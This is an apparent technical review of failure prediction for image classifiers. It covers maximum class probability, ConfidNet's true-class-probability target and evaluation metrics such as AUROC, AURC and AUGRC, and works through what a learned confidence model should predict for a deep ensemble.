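# Learned Confidence Estimators for Failure Prediction in Deep Ensembles

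## Failure prediction and deep ensembles

Failure prediction is the task of ranking a classifier's predictions so that wrong ones receive lower confidence than right ones. The classifier here is a neural network that sorts inputs, usually images, into a fixed list of classes. Its output already contains a rough measure of confidence, but researchers have also trained a second model, called a confidence model, to score how much each prediction can be trusted. Most of that work concerns single networks. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several networks of the same design, trained separately from different random starting weights. How to train a confidence model for an ensemble is much less settled.

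### Softmax probabilities, encoder and head

A classifier network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probabilities are therefore all positive and add up to one. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

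Such a network consists of an encoder and a head. The encoder, by far the larger part, turns the image into features, a list of numbers that summarise it. The head is a small set of layers that turns those features into an output. Because the two parts are separate, a trained encoder can serve more than one head. In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) kept a classifier's encoder and attached a new head that outputs a confidence score.

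The simplest confidence score is the maximum class probability (MCP), the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts, which is 0.67 in the example above. It needs no extra training, and many papers call it the maximum softmax probability or the softmax response. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made it the standard baseline, but also showed that it is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. The paper's network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was wrong on about 5% of the test images, and its MCP on those images averaged 80%. Correct predictions still tended to score higher, which is enough for failure prediction because only the order of the scores matters.

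### Handing a case to a human

A ranking becomes useful once somebody sets a threshold. The system acts on predictions above the threshold and, as Corbière and colleagues describe, can respond to those below it by handing the case to a human, switching to a backup with other sensors, or triggering an alarm. Researchers call this selective classification, or classification with a reject option. According to *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), Chow formulated the trade-off between errors and rejections, El-Yaniv and Wiener later formalized it, and Geifman and El-Yaniv then extended it to deep networks.

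Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained an ensemble of five networks to tell benign from malignant nodules. Their system sent an image to a radiologist if the networks disagreed too much or if the averaged probability of malignancy fell in a middle range. It sent 31% of 5,000 images from the collection used for development, each tested by networks that had not trained on it. With the same thresholds, it sent 84% of 614 images from another collection. A threshold that gives radiologists a tolerable workload on one source of images may therefore be useless on another.

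### How a deep ensemble is built

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the usual method for building a deep ensemble. Every member has the same architecture and trains on the whole training set. Members differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training examples. They train independently, so they can run in parallel. The paper recommends five members by default and proposes training on slightly perturbed inputs as an optional step.

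Older ensembles, especially those made of decision trees, often trained each member on a different random resample of the data, a method called bagging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse. A resample the same size as the original contains on average only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks generally gain from more data. Networks trained from different starting points can also reach different solutions, so they vary even when trained on the same data. Without bagging, each member sees every training example.

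To classify an input, the ensemble averages its members' probability vectors and predicts the class with the highest average probability. That probability is the ensemble's MCP. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) also computes MCP on the averaged vector when a prediction combines several sets of weights.

Suppose three members give the following probabilities to three classes:

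- (0.90, 0.10, 0.00)
- (0.70, 0.20, 0.10)
- (0.15, 0.80, 0.05)

The average is about (0.58, 0.37, 0.05). The ensemble predicts class one with an MCP of 0.58, although the members' own MCPs average 0.80. The ensemble's MCP cannot exceed the average of its members' MCPs, because no member gives any class a probability above its own MCP. It is lower than that average whenever the members do not all share a top class. The ensemble's MCP therefore partly reflects disagreement between members, but it stays high when they all make the same confident mistake.

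A deep ensemble with five members requires training, storing and running five networks, which Corbière considers inconvenient for a vehicle's on-board computer. Even so, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* describes deep ensembles as the standard non-Bayesian approach to predictive uncertainty.

### Measuring the quality of a ranking

A ten-class classifier might label three of five test images correctly, with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the other two incorrectly, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3.

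The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of right predictions that score above a threshold against the share of wrong predictions that do, as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel also describe the area as the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, three right and two wrong predictions make six pairs. If only one pair is in the wrong order, such as a right prediction scored 0.6 and a wrong one scored 0.7, the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

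AUROC can make a confidence score look better than it is when errors are rare. A second measure, AUPR-Error, treats errors as the items to find. It is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged predictions that are errors) against recall (the share of all errors that are flagged). In this example, the predictions with the lowest and third-lowest scores are errors, so precision is 1 at the first error and 2/3 at the second. One common way to compute the area is to average these precisions, which gives 0.83, coincidentally the same as the AUROC. Random scores would give roughly the error rate, which is 0.4 here.

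AUPR-Error depends on the error rate, so it can rise even when AUROC falls. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the AUROC of MCP fell from 93% on CIFAR-10 to 87% on CIFAR-100, which is harder and has a hundred classes. AUPR-Error rose from 43% to 62% as the error rate rose from 5% to 21%.

The third measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is closer to practical use. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those it accepts. Lowering the threshold traces the curve. In the example, the selective risk is 0 after one acceptance, 0 after two, 1/3 after three, 1/4 after four and 2/5 after all five. The AURC is the mean of these values, 0.197, and a lower AURC is better.

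Some of that area is unavoidable. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains that a perfect ranking at a given accuracy accepts every correct prediction before any incorrect one. Its selective risk is zero until coverage equals the accuracy, and must then rise. For the five images, the perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.13. Subtracting this minimum from the actual AURC gives the excess AURC (E-AURC), which is 0.067 here. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) presents E-AURC as a way to compare models with different predictive performance.

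Rounding error can distort any of these figures. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that computing softmax in 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of MCP was 86% in 32-bit arithmetic and 95% in 64-bit. A confidence model that appears to beat MCP by a few points may therefore owe its lead to rounding error in the MCP scores.

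### Comparing an ensemble with a single network

Ensembling usually changes some of the predictions, and therefore which ones are errors. Suppose an ensemble correctly classifies the image that the single network got wrong with a score of 0.3, and gives it a score of 0.5. If nothing else changes, the correct predictions have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the only error has a score of 0.7.

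| Measure | Better when | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | higher | 60% | 80% |
| AUROC | higher | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| AUPR-Error | higher | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| AURC | lower | 0.197 | 0.157 |
| E-AURC | lower | 0.067 | 0.117 |

The ensemble makes fewer mistakes, and its accepted predictions include no new ones at any threshold. Its AUROC still falls to chance because the ensemble removed the error that was easiest to detect. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, explain that each model's right and wrong answers define a separate detection problem, so the AUROCs of two models measure performance on different problems. Jaeger and colleagues add that a method that harms the classifier can raise AUROC by adding easily detected failures.

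Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC because it reflects both accuracy and ranking. One of their comparisons resembles the ensemble case. It compares ConfidNet, Corbière and colleagues' confidence model, with the MCP of a prediction averaged over 50 passes through one network, with a random part of the network switched off each time (Monte Carlo dropout). ConfidNet learns to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. It had the better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The dropout classifier was more accurate, however, and had the better AURC on both, at 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100 (in thousandths). The CIFAR-10 margin is under 2% and should carry little weight, but the CIFAR-100 margin is more substantial.

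AURC is also flawed, because it gives too much weight to errors near the top of the confidence ranking. Such an error counts at almost every level of coverage, and at low coverage it is one of very few accepted predictions. Among 1,000 predictions, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to the AURC as an error in 500th place. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports a case on CIFAR-10 in which one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC. The cause was a few very confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. The paper also cites evidence that E-AURC, which was designed to remove the influence of accuracy, does not fully do so.

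Their replacement is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions, including the rejected ones, so that the error in first place weighs only about twice as much as the one in 500th. For ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, with accuracy *a*, it reduces to

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · *a* · (1 − *a*) + ½ (1 − *a*)²

The first term measures bad ordering, and the second remains even when the ranking is perfect. In the example, AUGRC falls from 0.12 for the single network to 0.10 for the ensemble, and AURC also favors the ensemble. The two metrics can disagree, however. When Traub and colleagues scored 13 confidence methods with both, the top three changed on five of six datasets. A comparison between an ensemble with one confidence score and a single network with another therefore needs to include the accuracy of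 each, and preferably AUGRC as well as AURC.

Even AUROC is a fair way to compare a confidence model with the ensemble's own MCP if the confidence model leaves the ensemble's answers unchanged, because both are then evaluated on the same errors. The confidence model can improve on MCP only by ranking the predictions differently. Rabanser and Papernot found that merely rescaling the scores, as common methods of correcting overconfidence do, helps little because it rarely moves one prediction past another. Scores that use richer features or combine several models produced better rankings. An ensemble's MCP already combines several models, but it uses only their final probabilities. The question is whether a confidence model that is trained on labelled examples and also has access to the features can rank the ensemble's errors better than MCP does.

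## How a confidence model is trained for one network

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) proposed the true class probability (TCP) as a better confidence score than MCP. TCP is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Computing it requires the correct label, which nobody has for a new image, so they trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate TCP. Corbière and colleagues repeated and extended the experiments in 2020.

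### The true class probability

In the earlier three-class example, the network gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so MCP is 0.67. If class one is correct, TCP is also 0.67, but if class two is correct, the prediction is wrong and TCP is 0.24.

MCP is by definition the largest of the predicted probabilities, so it is often high even when the prediction is wrong. TCP equals MCP for every correct prediction and is lower for every wrong one, so TCP ranks a correct prediction above a wrong one whenever MCP does. The AUROC of TCP is therefore never below that of MCP on the same predictions.

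TCP also comes with two guarantees. For a classifier with *K* classes:

- If TCP is above 1/2, the prediction is right. The other classes share less than 1/2 between them, so none of them can have a higher probability than the correct class.
- If TCP is below 1/*K*, the prediction is wrong. Were it right, TCP would be the largest of the *K* probabilities, so all of them would be below 1/*K* and their sum would be below 1. Probabilities must add up to exactly 1.

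When the TCP is between 1/*K* and 1/2, the prediction can be right or wrong. With ten classes, a prediction with a TCP of 0.45 is wrong if another class has a probability of 0.50, while one with a TCP of 0.30 is right if the other nine classes share the remaining 0.70 equally. Ranking by TCP would then put the wrong prediction above the right one. Corbière and colleagues found very little of this overlap on CIFAR-10 and suggest that overconfidence may be the reason. A network that puts nearly all its probability on one class has a TCP near 1 when it is right and near 0 when it is wrong.

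They also defined a ratio variant, TCP divided by MCP. It is exactly 1 for every right prediction and, ties aside, below 1 for every wrong one, so it separates the two perfectly. In the example above, the ratio is about 0.36 if class two is correct. But a confidence model must then learn to output the same value for every right prediction, no matter how clear the image is. On CIFAR-10, the ratio gave an AUPR-Error of 48.8%, compared with 49.9% for plain TCP. The ratio did better on CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the network classifies every pixel, with 51.4% compared with 50.5%. Corbière and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of errors available for training, which is much larger when every pixel is an example.

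### How ConfidNet learns to estimate it

Training starts with a finished classifier, whose weights stay fixed. ConfidNet takes the features from the classifier's last layer before the class scores and passes them through five fully connected layers. A final sigmoid maps the output to a number between 0 and 1. Corbière and colleagues found that adding more layers made no difference.

For each training image *xᵢ* with label *yᵢ*, the frozen classifier supplies the confidence target, TCP(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*). ConfidNet's own output is *c*(*xᵢ*), and training minimises the mean squared error over *N* images:

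loss = (1/*N*) Σ (*c*(*xᵢ*) − TCP(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*))²

Training has two phases. The first trains only the five new layers, using the classifier's encoder without changing it. The second trains those layers together with a separate copy of the encoder. The classifier still uses the original encoder, so its predictions do not change.

To keep the copy close to the original, Corbière and colleagues lowered the learning rate in the second phase and turned off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. Fine-tuning with dropout on did not improve the results.

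The confidence model thus starts with the weights of the network it evaluates. Its initial features are the ones that network uses to compute its probabilities, and the five new layers have already been trained on them. Each member of a deep ensemble has a different encoder, so there is no single encoder to copy.

### What the estimate can and cannot tell

The two guarantees hold for TCP itself, but ConfidNet only estimates TCP, so an estimate of 0.6 does not prove that a prediction is right.

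The squared error also determines what the estimate should be when an image leaves some doubt about its label. The best possible output is then the average TCP over the labels that such an image might have. If *pₖ* is the probability that the classifier gives to class *k*, and *qₖ* is how often class *k* is actually correct for images with the same features, the average is

*q₁p₁* + *q₂p₂* + … + *q_K p_K*

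Suppose the classifier's probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 match the actual class frequencies. The average probability it gives the correct class is then about 0.51, which anyone could compute from the classifier's output without training a second network. If the actual frequencies are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 instead, the average drops to about 0.35. A confidence model therefore adds information only where it can detect from the features that the classifier's probabilities don't match the actual frequencies.

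The confidence model has to learn from examples on which the classifier fails, and these are scarce. The classifier is usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which for each image is the negative logarithm of the true class probability (TCP), so training pushes TCP towards 1 on the training images. The CIFAR-100 classifier of Corbière and colleagues was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of held-out images. They nevertheless trained ConfidNet on the training images by default, and tested training it on held-out images as an alternative.

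### Results on small images

Corbière and colleagues compared ConfidNet with three other scores. The first, MCP, was the baseline. The second was based on the entropy of the averaged probabilities from Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how widely they are spread. The third, Jiang and colleagues' Trust Score, uses distances to training examples. It divides an image's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class.

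The table gives AUPR-Error followed by AUROC, both in percent and averaged over five runs. MNIST contains handwritten digits and SVHN photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and classifier | MCP | Monte Carlo dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.3 / 97.3 | 41.0 / 97.1 | 52.1 / 97.4 | 59.7 / 97.9 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 36.1 / 98.5 | 42.1 / 98.5 | 33.5 / 98.2 | 45.5 / 98.7 |
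| SVHN, small convolutional network | 46.2 / 92.9 | 45.2 / 92.8 | 44.8 / 92.7 | 48.6 / 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.4 / 91.2 | 48.1 / 90.7 | 41.8 / 87.9 | 53.7 / 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.3 / 85.9 | 71.9 / 86.7 | 66.8 / 84.4 | 73.6 / 87.2 |

ConfidNet has the highest value in every row on both measures. Its lead over MCP in AUPR-Error ranges from 12 points on the simplest MNIST network to about 2 points on SVHN and CIFAR-100. Its lead in AUROC never exceeds 1.4 points. Trust Score does well only on the simplest network. The paper suggests that distances become less informative when the features have many dimensions.

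Entropy has a different weakness, because it ignores which class has which probability. If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01, the entropy is the same whether the correct class has the 0.65 or the 0.34. MCP is also 0.65 in both cases. A confidence model can tell the two cases apart if the images' features differ in a way that predicts errors. In an example that the paper selected from SVHN, a wrong and a right prediction had equal entropy. ConfidNet scored them 0.45 and 0.89, a wider gap than MCP's 0.60 and 0.82.

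The paper's claim that ConfidNet beats the other methods in every setting does not hold for AURC. On CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo dropout had an AURC of 101.4 (in thousandths, lower is better), against 108.5 for ConfidNet and 113.2 for MCP.

Fine-tuning the copied encoder mattered more on CIFAR-100 than on MNIST. On MNIST with the small convolutional network, ConfidNet reached an AUPR-Error of 44.5% with the encoder frozen, compared with 36.1% for MCP, and fine-tuning added only a point. On CIFAR-100, the frozen version reached 71.3%, the same as MCP, so the whole gain came from fine-tuning. This phase gives the confidence model its own encoder, which doubles the computation for each image. Corbière and colleagues report that the classifier and confidence model together still predict failures better than an ensemble of two classifiers.

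### Why squared error and not a right-or-wrong label

Failure prediction only needs to separate right from wrong predictions, and Corbière and colleagues tested three losses that target this more directly than TCP does. Binary cross-entropy trains the confidence model to output 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Focal loss is a version of binary cross-entropy that gives more weight to examples the confidence model predicts poorly. A ranking loss compares predictions within a batch and penalises the model for scoring a wrong one above a right one.

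| AUPR-Error (%) | Squared error to TCP | Binary cross-entropy | Focal | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 50.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.9 | 48.0 | 47.8 | 44.0 |

The ranking loss did worst, although it comes closest to what AUROC measures. On CIFAR-10 it fell below MCP, which scored 45.4% in the corresponding 2019 experiment. Corbière and colleagues' explanation is that TCP carries more information per example. A barely correct prediction and a very confident correct one get the same right-or-wrong label, but their TCP values might be 0.51 and 0.99. With TCP, the model can therefore learn something about difficulty from the many correct predictions, which helps when errors are few.

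The evidence for this is modest. The lead over binary cross-entropy on SVHN is only 0.7 points, and ConfidNet's AUPR-Error on SVHN varied by about one point between runs in the 2020 experiments. The two-point lead on CIFAR-10 is more convincing, since runs there varied by about half a point.

### Broader tests

Jaeger and colleagues tested ConfidNet on six image collections, including three that its inventors had not used. Of those three, iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, BREEDS groups ImageNet photographs into broader classes, and CAMELYON contains tissue images for detecting tumours. The table gives AURC in thousandths on ordinary test images. The dropout column uses the MCP of the averaged prediction.

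| Dataset | MCP | MCP with Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.81 |

ConfidNet beat plain MCP on three of the six datasets and the dropout version of MCP on one. On iWildCam, its AURC (lower is better) was more than twice MCP's. On CAMELYON, its AURC was half of MCP's, but the results varied so much that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs instead of five.

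Jaeger and colleagues also tested images that differed from the training data, such as blurred photographs or animals of an unfamiliar breed. ConfidNet mostly scored close to MCP on these. It was slightly better on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (88.8 against 93.0) and again about twice as bad on iWildCam (144 against 69.5). They concluded that no method they tested beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures.

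Dropout owes part of its lead to the more accurate classifier, but that does not explain ConfidNet's losses to plain MCP.

The two groups' results also conflict on CIFAR-100, where ConfidNet had a better AURC than MCP in the original experiments but a worse one in Jaeger and colleagues' experiments. Jaeger and colleagues' classifier was right on 73% of test images, while the original classifier was right on 66% of held-out images. ConfidNet may have more room to improve on MCP when the classifier is weaker, but two experiments with different set-ups are not enough to establish that.

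### ImageNet

The datasets in the original experiments have at most 100 classes and very small images. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images. They took two published classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) with 83.9% accuracy and a ResNet-50 with 68.7%. As with ConfidNet, they froze the classifier and trained a confidence model on the classifier's training images. The confidence model was a pretrained encoder, fully fine-tuned, followed by a single linear layer.

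A confidence model initialized from the ViT's encoder and used to predict the ViT's failures reached an AUROC of only 60.1% with TCP as the target. Binary cross-entropy and focal loss gave 51.6% and 52.4%, barely better than chance. Luo and colleagues attribute these results to overfitting to training data in which correct predictions far outnumber wrong ones.

Their remedy, the steep slope loss, uses right-or-wrong labels. It converts the model's raw score *z* into *z*/(1 + |*z*|), which lies between −1 and 1. The loss falls exponentially to zero as this number approaches 1 for a right prediction or −1 for a wrong one. Separate constants set the steepness for right and wrong predictions. For the ViT they were 1 and 3, so a wrong prediction scored as fully right gives a loss of about 20, while a right prediction scored as fully wrong gives about 2.4. This keeps the rare errors from being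 outweighed by the many right predictions. AUROC rose to 73.7%.

Luo and colleagues report that the TCP model recognised 0% of the ViT's errors, but they counted an error as recognised only if the TCP model gave it a score below 1/*K*, which is 0.001 on ImageNet. The TCP model also scored 0% by this rule on MNIST, where its AUROC was 98.8%. The rule therefore shows little about ranking, and the low AUROC on ImageNet is stronger evidence against TCP.

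Their AUPR-Error figures for ImageNet aren't useful either. The steep slope model has an AUPR-Error of 10.3% on the ViT, below the 16% that random scores would give, and no ranking with an AUROC of 73.7% can have an AUPR-Error that low. Reversing the scores in the calculation would produce this pattern.

The ImageNet comparison also lacks MCP. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) later measured MCP's AUROC on ImageNet at 87.8% and 86.5% for two ViTs of the same design and size. The comparison is rough because the trained weights may differ from those that Luo and colleagues used, but the gap of about 13 points suggests that the steep slope model was still well behind MCP, which needs no training.

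### Learned confidence in 2026

MCP remains the score that new methods need to outperform. Shin and Kim compared 19 existing scores, none of which involved training a new confidence model, by testing five ImageNet classifiers on corrupted photographs and images from unusual sources. For the ViT, MCP had an average AUROC of 85.4% over these tests, compared with 82.6% for Trust Score.

Their own method, CANARY, also needs no training by gradient descent. It removes from an image's features the directions in which the training features vary most. It then measures how far the remaining features are from the remaining features of correctly classified training images in the predicted class, and combines this distance with MCP. CANARY raised AUROC from 85.4% to 85.5% on the ViT and from 83.2% to 84.1% on EfficientNet-B4, where MCP alone was weaker.

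The CANARY experiments help explain why MCP is hard to beat. Measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to the whole training set improved AUROC by 5.6 points when the distance was the only score. When Shin and Kim combined the distance with MCP, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because MCP already contained most of the distance's information about the class. A trained confidence model uses the same kind of features and probably has the same overlap with MCP, although Shin and Kim did not test one.

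Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) change the classifier instead. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, they work with classifiers that combine video with other inputs, such as sound. Their training penalises the classifier when its combined prediction is less confident than the prediction from one input alone. They also add artificial failures to the training by swapping features between inputs. At test time the confidence score is simply MCP. They mention learned confidence as an established approach but do not include ConfidNet in their comparison. Their results therefore show how strong MCP still is, but not how a ConfidNet trained on a current classifier would perform.

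### Starting from another network's encoder

Luo and colleagues also tested confidence models that start from a different network than the one they judge. The table gives AUROC in percent. Only rows with the same judged network are comparable.

| Network judged | Starting encoder | TCP target | Steep slope loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ViT | 60.1 | 73.7 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 55.6 | 64.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
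| ResNet-50 | ViT | 66.2 | 74.3 |

Starting the confidence model from the ViT encoder worked better in both cases, even for judging the ResNet. A confidence model can therefore learn to judge a network without starting from that network's weights, and a stronger encoder from another network can work better than the judged network's own. The ViT encoder probably helps because the ViT correctly classifies many images that the ResNet gets wrong.

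The experiment cannot separate the benefit of a better encoder from the harm of an unfamiliar one, because the two networks differ in both design and accuracy. Members of a deep ensemble share a design and usually have similar accuracy, so using another member's encoder would bring the mismatch without the benefit of a stronger encoder.

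## What a confidence model should predict for an ensemble

A single network produces one TCP for each labelled image, while an ensemble of five networks produces five. Corbière calls the TCP of the averaged prediction the straightforward confidence target for an ensemble. He had difficulty getting a confidence model to converge on it in preliminary experiments, but gives no figures. How easy a target is to learn doesn't determine whether it is the right one. We can work out mostly by algebra what each candidate target would achieve if a model learned it perfectly.

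### The averaged TCP

If member *m* of an ensemble with *M* members gives class *k* the probability *pₘ*(*k*), the averaged prediction gives that class

*p̄*(*k*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ *pₘ*(*k*)

When *k* is the correct class *y*, the left side is the TCP of the averaged prediction and the right side is the mean of the members' TCPs, so the two are equal.

It also makes no difference whether a confidence model trains on the average or on all the members' TCPs at once. If the members' TCPs on an image are *t*₁ to *t_M*, with mean *t̄*, the total squared error of an output *c* is

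Σₘ (*c* − *tₘ*)² = *M* (*c* − *t̄*)² + Σₘ (*tₘ* − *t̄*)²

The last term does not depend on *c*, so the best output is *t̄* either way. Disagreement between the members' TCPs only increases the loss. For example, members with TCPs of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 produce the same target as three members with a TCP of 0.5 each.

Unlike TCP, the ensemble's MCP is lower than the mean of its members' MCPs when the members have different top classes. The ensemble's cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of its TCP, is also lower than the mean of its members' losses when their TCPs differ. For members with TCPs of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, the mean loss is 0.97, but the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.76.

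### The guarantees and the undecided range

The averaged prediction is also a probability distribution, so the two guarantees for a single network hold for the ensemble. The ensemble is right if its averaged TCP is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below 1/*K*.

Neither guarantee applies to the individual members. With three classes and member TCPs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.63 and the ensemble is right, but the third member is wrong. With TCPs of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.27 and the ensemble is wrong, but the first member is right.

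An averaged TCP between 1/*K* and 1/2 does not determine whether the ensemble is right. The following two ensembles classify an image from class one.

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Member 2 | (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.78, 0.02) |
| Member 3 | (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) | (0.30, 0.68, 0.02) |
| Average | (0.467, 0.450, 0.083) | (0.467, 0.503, 0.030) |
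| Ensemble's answer | class one, right | class two, wrong |
| Averaged TCP | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| Ensemble's MCP | 0.467 | 0.503 |

Each member has the same TCP in both ensembles, and in both only the first member is right. Knowing every member's TCP and which members are right is therefore not enough to tell which ensemble is wrong. That depends on how the members divide the remaining probability between the two wrong classes. MCP does no better here, because it is higher for the ensemble that is wrong.

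### Why averaging can leave more cases undecided

Corbière and colleagues found little overlap in this range for single networks, probably because overconfident networks rarely have intermediate TCPs. Averaging overconfident members can produce the intermediate values that each member rarely produces on its own. Suppose that five members each put nearly all their probability on one of ten classes. The averaged TCP is then close to the share of members that chose the correct class. If one or two members are correct, it is about 0.2 or 0.4, which falls in the undecided range for ten classes, 0.1 to 0.5. With two correct members, the ensemble is right if the other three choose three different classes and wrong if they all choose the same one, but the averaged TCP is about 0.4 either way.

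Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, show that averaging lowers confidence more when the members differ more. For two classes, they define a score that is positive for an overconfident classifier and negative for an underconfident one. Averaging reduces the score by

(1/*M*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*)²

where *pᵢ* is the probability that member *i* gives to one of the classes, and the reduction is then averaged over all images. Two members with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on an image reduce the score by 0.08 there, while two that agree leave it unchanged. The effect also appeared in practice when they averaged 30 networks on each of three image datasets. The averages were consistently less confident than the individual networks.

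Those experiments measured confidence rather than averaged TCP, so we can only infer that ensembles have more undecided cases than single networks. The difference should be small on datasets where the members nearly always agree.

### Dividing by the ensemble's MCP

The ratio variant of TCP removes the ambiguity, as it does for a single network. For an ensemble, the ratio is the averaged TCP divided by the ensemble's MCP, which gives 1 for ensemble A and 0.93 for ensemble B.

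The ratio has to be computed after averaging the members' probabilities. In ensemble A, the members' own ratios are 1, 0.29 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.60, although the ensemble is right. Averaging separate estimates of the members' ratios therefore does not give the ensemble's ratio, whereas averaging estimates of their TCPs does give the averaged TCP.

A confidence model may be unable to learn to separate right answers from wrong ones even when its target separates them perfectly. The ratios of ensembles A and B differ by only 0.07, so a model that outputs 1 for ensemble B adds 0.005 to the squared error. Near misses are common in the undecided range, and their ratios are close to those of right answers.

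### The ideal output when the target is TCP

The ideal output for an ensemble has the same form as for a single network, with the averaged prediction in place of the network's own. If class *k* is correct with probability *qₖ* for a given input, the ideal output for the averaged TCP is

*q*₁*p̄*(1) + *q*₂*p̄*(2) + … + *q_K p̄*(*K*)

If the averaged prediction exactly matches the true probabilities, every *qₖ* equals *p̄*(*k*), and the ideal output is the sum of the squared averaged probabilities, which can be computed without a trained confidence model.

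In *DOCTOR*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) use this sum of squares as a confidence score for single networks. The sum is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the network's prediction match. They report that their method detected errors better than several existing scores, including MCP, on image and sentiment datasets.

With two classes, the sum of squares ranks predictions exactly as MCP does, because both rise as the prediction moves away from an even split. With three or more classes, the two scores can disagree. Consider two predictions:

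- (0.50, 0.50, 0.00), with an MCP of 0.50 and a sum of squares of 0.50
- (0.55, 0.225, 0.225), with an MCP of 0.55 and a sum of squares of 0.40

If these are the true probabilities, the second prediction is more likely to be right. Only MCP ranks it higher. The sum of squares is larger for the first prediction because it assigns one class zero probability, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

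Granese and colleagues also prove that, when the network's probabilities are exact, the chance of error lies between 1 − √*S* and 1 − *S*, where *S* is the sum of squares. The range is 0.29 to 0.50 for the first prediction and 0.36 to 0.60 for the second. These ranges overlap, so *S* alone is not enough to tell which prediction is riskier. The ranges widen as the network's probabilities move away from the true ones.

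When the averaged probabilities are exact, then, a confidence model that learned the averaged TCP perfectly could rank errors worse than MCP.

### How far the averaged prediction is from the truth

Averaging probabilities can make an ensemble underconfident even when its members are calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of its answers with an MCP of 0.7 are correct. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that averaging calibrated members does not generally produce a calibrated ensemble. Suppose every member is calibrated and right on 70% of images. The members' MCPs then average 0.70, and the ensemble's average MCP cannot be higher. If the ensemble is right on 75% of images, it is underconfident by at least five percentage points. An ensemble that is more accurate than its members can be calibrated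 only if the members are overconfident.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports the same pattern in climate forecasts. Deep ensembles forecasting El Niño and related conditions gave probabilities that were too low, mostly in short-range forecasts. The paper corrected this with temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. A *T* below 1 makes the prediction more confident.

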